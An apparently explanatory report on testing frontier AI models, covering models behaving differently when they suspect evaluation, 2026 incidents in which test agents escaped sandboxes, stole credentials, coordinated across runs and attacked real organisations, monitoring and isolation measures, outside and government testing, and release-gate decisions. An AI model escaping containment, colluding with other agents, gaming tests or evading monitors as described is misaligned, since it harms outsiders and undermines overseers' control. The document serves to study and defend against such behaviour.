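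Models seem to differ in how much their behaviour changes when they are aware that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

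The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might continue despite a warning to finish the task. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the true purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them a false one lowered them.

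That may help explain peralice's result, since the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. It also means evaluators can't correct for awareness by lowering every score by the same amount. They would need to know what the model thought they were looking for.

Bad behaviour in a test still counts, even if the model says the setting is fake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran a cyber evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the task. The model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A developer that dismissed such failures because the model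 had called the setting fake would be relying on a claim that the model also makes when the setting is real.

Developers have responded partly by making tests more realistic. Using real conversations helps most, because they contain few of the clues that reveal an artificial test. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of awareness about as often in simulated deployments as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The advantage is smaller for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had stated a suspicion that it was being tested, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Stated suspicion therefore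 doesn't explain Astra's lead, but the models may also have had suspicions they didn't state, which could explain it.

Researchers study a model's internal activity to look for unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

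Researchers can estimate how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by weakening the internal features linked to suspicion and running the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment of this kind from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. The original test had probably made the model look better behaved than it was, although altering a model's internal activity can also disrupt it in ways unrelated to suspicion.

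## Keeping the tests themselves from causing harm

Testing an agent means letting it act, so a capable agent can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. Cyber tests carry the most risk. They give the agent a command line, a difficult goal and sometimes an internet connection, often with the safeguards off so that evaluators can see its full ability. As Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests also favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. Rare behaviour is likely to occur over that many runs. If an agent attacks an outside system in one run in 1,000, there is a 99% chance of at least one attack in 5,000 independent runs.

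### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers. They took login credentials and copied four private collections of source code. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services.

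The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet connection. But they could install software through an internal package server that fetched it from outside, and many runs shared one login to that server. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and used them to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another there, so an agent in one run could use credentials found by an agent in another run.

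OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this well before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent in a training run sent the first message, asking for a file that its task required but it could not reach. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package server. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

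The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July and concerned an attack on its own infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in and 23 days after the June alert. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. At OpenAI, people had already noticed the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

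Some of the tasks may have been impossible, which helps explain why the agents went so far. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The research model had also learned bad habits in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

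OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, shut down the research model and removed the package server from these environments. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitor for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The monitor adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

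According to OpenAI, this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The early warning would have mattered because, on 11 July, only 29 minutes passed between an agent uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face and agents sharing the credentials it had exposed. If the monitor had reacted only to that upload, and the security team had spent half an hour checking the alert, its response could have come too late.

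### The July test at the AI Security Institute

Later that month, agents being tested at AISI attacked outsiders using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

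In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

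The behaviour began on 25 July and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no monitor designed to track the agents' actions, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued longer.

Faulty tasks contributed to this behaviour, as they did at OpenAI. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the task. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so faulty tasks do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit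 that judgement quickly enough.

AISI now requires a justification for each use of the internet and is adding narrower network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

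These cases were hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident in that set, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found no further cases as serious as those four.

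Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

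In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released the year before, and filling in a form takes no hacking skill. Precautions reserved for the strongest unreleased models would therefore not have covered this case. Anthropic took the broader step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

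### Gates before internal use

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that testing a model just before its public release comes too late for some risks. It compared the practice to crash-testing cars, an approach that makes sense when the main danger comes from customers using the product. With a powerful model, the danger starts before release. A thief could steal the weights, an employee could secretly misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Stopping all use of the model would not remove the risk of theft, because the weights would still exist.

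METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants developers to forecast their next models' capabilities and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It asks them to secure their weights before building stronger models and to tell the public how they make these decisions. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for METR's position, because OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that did most of the damage. A test required only before release would not have applied to that model.

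A developer can require a review before internal deployment, which addresses much of the risk from staff using a model widely before anyone has examined it. The review protects less against theft, since the weights already exist by then, and it cannot prevent harm during training or during the tests it requires. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the first signs of trouble had appeared in training.

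Anthropic used such a gate for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to staff, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, but Anthropic reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions. It also found some of the problems in its own safety processes only after it had begun using the model. A day of testing can reveal common faults but miss rare ones that may take weeks of ordinary use to appear.

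For Astra, OpenAI set conditions for each activity as well as for the model. In August, when it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Work could resume once it moved to a more secure environment, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Much of the work was still paused on 18 August. Setting conditions for each activity is slower than making a single decision about the model, but it covers training and testing, which a review before internal deployment does not.

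The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November 2026 gives staff time to find problems before a new frontier model helps to build its successor. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how closely staff watch the model during that time. AISI discovered its incident in three days, but OpenAI took 23 days to trace the June alert to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's January incident was not discovered for months.

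### Pauses in training

The incidents also led both companies to pause some training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety before its two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were a response to Astra's cyber ability as well as to the Hugging Face incident. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company had committed to a pause if a model reached Critical.

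Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a live monitor for that training. It had no standing promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but rolled this back in February.

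Anthropic had found problems in its training tasks before the incidents. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and it flagged over 10% for faults such as rewarding cheating or being impossible to solve. To study the effects of such faults, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved far less badly. Pausing to repair training tasks can therefore make later tests safer, though Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of the incidents.

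### Isolation and realism

In a follow-up to its incident report, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The simplest way is to seal them. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work without internet access by default, and follows the same rules itself. The only outside connection should be to the model, and evaluators should check this before every evaluation.

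Before the real test, evaluators should have the model try to break out of its sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task is solvable. The prompt should tell the model what it may and may not do, for example "You should not access the internet". If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, as happened at Anthropic's evaluation partner, the model may doubt that the systems it finds are real. In one of those incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

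A sealed environment can make a model look weaker than it is. Real attackers download tools and read documentation online, and AISI had allowed internet access so that its tests would reflect what they can do. An artificial setting also makes a test easier for the model to recognise, which can change its behaviour. But internet access can also inflate a score, because an agent may find the answers online.

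Evaluators can get some of the benefits of both. They can give the agent stored copies of web pages and software, so that it can look things up without contacting live sites. The service that supplies the copies then needs its own protection, since OpenAI's package server was meant to be a safe substitute for direct access. Evaluators can also have a second model simulate the tools and websites, as Anthropic did with the model it had trained to cheat. This puts no outsider at risk, and it suits tests of whether a model would attack, such as OpenAI's honeypot test. It is less suited to measuring whether an attack would work, because a simulated website may not respond as a real one would.

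Some tests will still need the live internet. For these, Anthropic requires that someone can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeds its declared scope. Its own monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, which leaves less time for damage than an alert alone. A monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning may still be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions, such as Mythos 5's conclusion that real people were simulated, could be harder to monitor. Network limits provide some protection in those cases because they apply regardless of the model's reasoning.

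## Evaluation by outside testers and governments

Most of the results so far come from developers testing models they want to sell. Outside testers have less reason to hope for a good score, and some of them know things the developer doesn't. But the developer decides what they can test and for how long.

### What an outside tester needs

Time is often what outside testers lack most. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers often get far less. Apollo Research and AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with Astra. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious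 problems, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. If they find no problems, it may be only because they ran out of time. AISI, for example, did not finish testing whether Astra could evade a monitor while working as an agent, so its findings on this come from simpler tests without tools.

Testers also need the version that the developer will release. A model can change a lot in 20 business days, so giving testers more time may mean giving them an older version. The developer can reduce this problem by letting them rerun a few tests on the final version. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI describes as representative.

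OpenAI gave SecureBio an ordinary pre-release version of Astra and a helpful-only version, and switched off the classifiers for the capability tests, to get around refusals. The helpful-only version rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and reached 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrote the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, but expert reviewers were unsure that the method would work in practice. The ordinary version scored 57.8% on the virology questions in SecureBio's test, excluding refusals, which is close to the figure of about 60% that OpenAI's own results give by the same method.

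Visible reasoning helps a tester tell whether a model failed, refused or held back. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days but had no access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. At the same reasoning effort, statements showing awareness of being tested appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. Apollo could not tell how much of that increase had come since Sol. AISI was supposed to receive summaries of Astra's reasoning through the ordinary interface, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

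Testers now learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to, even when it is complete, because models can solve longer problems without writing any reasoning down. AISI estimated how long people need to solve the competition mathematics problems that a model can solve this way with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, though AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure.

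Finally, testers need to be free to publish. OpenAI's system card mentions that the security firm Irregular saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the browser's content sandbox was switched off during the browser attack it describes, so the attack alone would not fully compromise an ordinary browser. A more serious omission concerns AISI's simulations, for which the system card gives the rate at which Astra attacked outsiders but no rate for earlier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days after the release, reports that Astra attacked more often than Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra may still be better behaved overall, as OpenAI maintains, but someone who read only the system card would not know about this exception.

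### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Business days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, classifiers on or off | System prompt, tools, risky topics in the training data, how the safeguards perform | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model |
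| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, sampling settings, token probabilities, classifier responses | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activations and gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

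Outside testers can learn more about a model when they have deeper access to it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a question with a particular dangerous sentence. A tester who can only read answers would need to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see token probabilities can feed the model the question and that sentence once, then multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens to get the figure directly. This works only for wording the tester has thought of, so it doesn't replace sampling. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, and white-box access lets testers look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's internal activity.

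By these standards, Apollo's three days with Astra do not meet even the lowest level. The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra had one element of AL2, because they could see which safeguard had blocked a request. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

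Developers have reasons to be careful about giving outside testers access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, a helpful-only version would be useful to criminals, and a firm that tests for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts, log what they do and use confidentiality agreements. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but a strict confidentiality agreement could also stop testers from publishing. An outside tester running a model without its safeguards can also cause harm by accident, as AISI's July incident illustrates, and the developer has less control over the test.

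### Why Irregular and OpenAI got different results

Irregular and OpenAI's own experts both tested whether Astra could attack real products, and they came to different conclusions about the best-protected ones. Irregular used FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and devices. Each sets a goal that the tester can verify, with no planted flaw. Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and Sol 34 (15%). Irregular had predicted the difficulty of each challenge in advance:

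| Predicted difficulty | Sol's success | Astra's success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very good, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Elite challenges probably are harder, though. Astra failed all seven, which would happen only about 3% of the time if it had an independent 39% chance of solving each. But seven is a small sample, and a true success rate as high as 35% would still produce seven failures about 5% of the time.

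Astra's improvement was also uneven. On ten long attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. On short tasks that involved evading detection, the two were almost level, at 52% and 51%.

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break out of the current public version of a browser and defeat an operating system's protections.

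One likely explanation is that OpenAI let Astra work longer and with more agents. OpenAI allowed up to 64 subordinate agents, and Astra's first success against the browser came after 29 hours. If all 64 ran throughout, they worked for more than 1,800 agent-hours. Irregular does not report how long Astra worked on each challenge or with how many agents, but few testers could run that many agent-hours on each of 226 challenges. OpenAI also supplied source code and web access. Irregular's environments had no public internet, and to find a flaw in a phone's text messaging, Astra had to reverse engineer the components to learn how they worked.

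The targets also differed, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Even OpenAI's experts found out only after Astra's first success that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections.

The two tests also measured different things. OpenAI reports two successes but does not say how many other targets its experts tried, so its results give no success rate. Irregular's results are closer to a success rate, but only for the amount of effort it allowed. Rerunning the Elite challenges with OpenAI's set-up would help to distinguish between the explanations. If Astra then solved some of the challenges, effort and information would explain much of the difference in results.

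Later evidence supports OpenAI's more worrying conclusion. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's accompanying post of 1 December, both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while Sol never did. The network had no active defenders, a set-up error gave the models extra starting access, and AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI still considers the result to support OpenAI's Critical rating. A developer that finds a danger should therefore not dismiss its finding because an outside tester didn't find the same danger.

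### Government testing in the United States

CAISI and AISI have both tested models by agreement with the developers. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and AISI is a research organisation within a British ministry, not a regulator. In 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, when CAISI had a different name. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown both institutes how the companies' safeguards work, including known weaknesses.

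In June 2026, an executive order by President Trump gave a central role to a different body, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of agencies builds a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before they give them to selected "trusted partners".

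The US testing scheme is voluntary and covers only models' cyber abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by their August deadline. According to CBS News, the White House had still not published it on 10 September. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

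Meanwhile, the government had shown that it could stop a release without any such framework. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both models because of a jailbreak. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Under a published licensing law, though, developers would know what standard they had to meet.

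### What the British institute still receives

In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes one reason, "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials also wanted to secure US systems first. That is a good reason to give American agencies early access but a weaker one for making the British wait, because both can test at the same time.

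Anthropic then restricted AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cited Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the request. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) includes results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November. AISI therefore still gets strong models early, and sometimes without safeguards. But this access depends on the developers' cooperation,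 and the September request showed that Washington can easily interrupt that cooperation.

### How much weight to give outside tests

The main argument for independent testing, made by Charnock and colleagues, is that an outside tester has no clear stake in the release and a developer can't pick out the best runs from someone else's test. This argument is weaker for private firms, which need the developer's permission for their next test. Irregular, one such firm, praises OpenAI's commitment to testing in its report. The praise may be deserved, but Irregular also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

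Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they may know about attackers' methods and software flaws that can't be discussed in public. That secret knowledge is the best argument for a classified test, but neither the developer nor the public can check such a test. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres don't depend on developers' money, but many depend on the Defense Department's, so they could resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the government.

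Governments can use testing for purposes other than safety. According to Kommersant, Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If testers' access to models depends on such views, a model may miss a useful test for reasons unrelated to its safety.

Outside testers also usually can't stop a release. Before Astra's launch, AISI found that the model would attack outsiders in simulations, and OpenAI published the finding and released the model. OpenAI alone made that decision, and it may have been right, since the released version has classifiers that AISI had turned off.

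Some members of Congress want to change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is described as requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give the evaluators longer access. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

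Giving a regulator the power to block a release would give outside test results more force. It would also make errors and political pressure more harmful, because a faulty secret test could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through with official approval. The case for this power is therefore much stronger if the regulator publishes its standard and lets an independent reviewer check how it applies that standard, even if the test questions stay classified.

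## Deciding whether to release

For a small model, a program can make the release decision. TFX, Google's open-source software for running machine-learning pipelines, has a component called the Evaluator that checks each newly trained model against two kinds of limit: a fixed value threshold, such as an accuracy of at least 95%, and a change threshold relative to the last approved model, such as a drop of no more than 0.5 points. Engineers can set separate limits for each slice of the data. If the model meets all of them, the Evaluator marks it with a "blessing". Another component, the Pusher, copies a model to the live servers only if it has this mark. A team can also require a second blessing from a component that loads the model on a test server, which catches accurate models that crash when they start.

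The first model in a pipeline has no predecessor to compare it with, so only fixed limits apply to it. A team that sets only thresholds for change from the previous model therefore has no threshold that could block its first release.

### Setting the pass mark

A gate can make two mistakes: it can release a faulty model or reject a good one. Let p be the probability that a candidate is faulty, given its test results. Let R be the cost of releasing a faulty model and J the cost of rejecting a good one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when

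p × R < (1 − p) × J, or p < J / (R + J)

Suppose a faulty credit model would cost a lender $500,000 in bad loans before anyone noticed, and rejecting a good one would cost $20,000 in missed improvement before the next attempt. The lender should release a candidate only if the chance that it is faulty is below 20,000/520,000, or about 3.8%.

To turn that probability into a pass mark, the lender needs to know how earlier candidates turned out. Say that 80% of them were truly 0.5 points more accurate than the model in use, 20% were 0.5 points less accurate, and the test measures the difference with a standard error of 0.5 points. These are the results of four possible pass marks:

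| Measured gain required | Faulty models released | Good models rejected | Expected cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15.9% | 15.9% | $18,400 |
| 0.25 points | 6.7% | 30.9% | $11,600 |
| 0.5 points | 2.3% | 50.0% | $10,300 |
| 0.75 points | 0.6% | 69.1% | $11,700 |

The best pass mark is 0.46 points, where p equals 3.8%. It rejects almost half of the good candidates, which is worthwhile only because a bad release costs 25 times as much as a missed improvement. If a bad release cost $80,000, the best pass mark would be zero. This is one reason to release to a small fraction of users first, since a fault then does less damage and the lender can set a lower pass mark. A bigger test helps even more. With four times as many examples, the standard error halves, the best pass mark drops to 0.11 points and the expected cost falls to about $1,700.

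### The GPT-4o update

An automatic gate depends only on what someone has chosen to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Among other changes, it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. OpenAI relied on these results, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that could have confirmed their impression.

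The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision. A larger live comparison would probably not have prevented this mistake. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so users gave the new version better ratings for the fault that the testers had noticed.

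OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks, and let some users try updates early and give feedback. It also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. This gives testers' doubts more influence, but someone still has to decide how much a vague doubt should count.

### Why the largest decisions rest on judgement

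The cost formula is little help with a model that might contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a wrong release would cost $200 billion and a needless delay $1 billion, the developer should release only if the chance of that harm is below about 0.5%. The developer should therefore release if the chance is 0.1% and delay if it is 2%, but no existing test can distinguish the two. There is also no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the error rates, whereas the lender had past records for its credit models.

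Developers therefore ask whether the evidence as a whole makes a good enough case. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and its reviewers can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an expert attack on the model. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July calls for "a strong argument" that a risk is contained. Earlier versions listed specific controls for each level of danger, but Anthropic came to regard this approach as too rigid for future models. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and aims to balance safety with innovation.

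AI companies usually don't state how much risk they consider acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

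### Who recommends, decides and oversees

The developers differ in how clearly they identify the people responsible. Amazon, for example, says that a report that a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built the model.

| Developer | Assesses or recommends | Decides | Oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
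| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person they designate | Board committee on safety and security; the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outside ones as needed | An "appropriate governance function" | Unnamed governance bodies |
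| Amazon | The team that ran the tests | Senior leadership | A company-wide responsible AI programme |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. Its independence is limited because the company's leadership appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms, may reject its advice and can decide without it. The board is the real check on the chief executive. It can overturn a decision but does not have to approve one first.

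At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision together. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the Trust usually don't vote on the assessment, but Anthropic needs them to approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

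Google DeepMind's framework requires approval for external releases and high-risk internal uses of a model that has reached one of its thresholds, but it does not specify who approves them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for its sales. At Amazon, senior leaders review the safeguard tests and make the final "go/no-go" decision. Amazon's framework gives the board no separate role.

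### When competitors are less careful

A careful developer might hold back a model while a careless one releases something just as dangerous. The public would then face the danger anyway, without the careful developer's products or safety research. Three of the four policies allow for this possibility.

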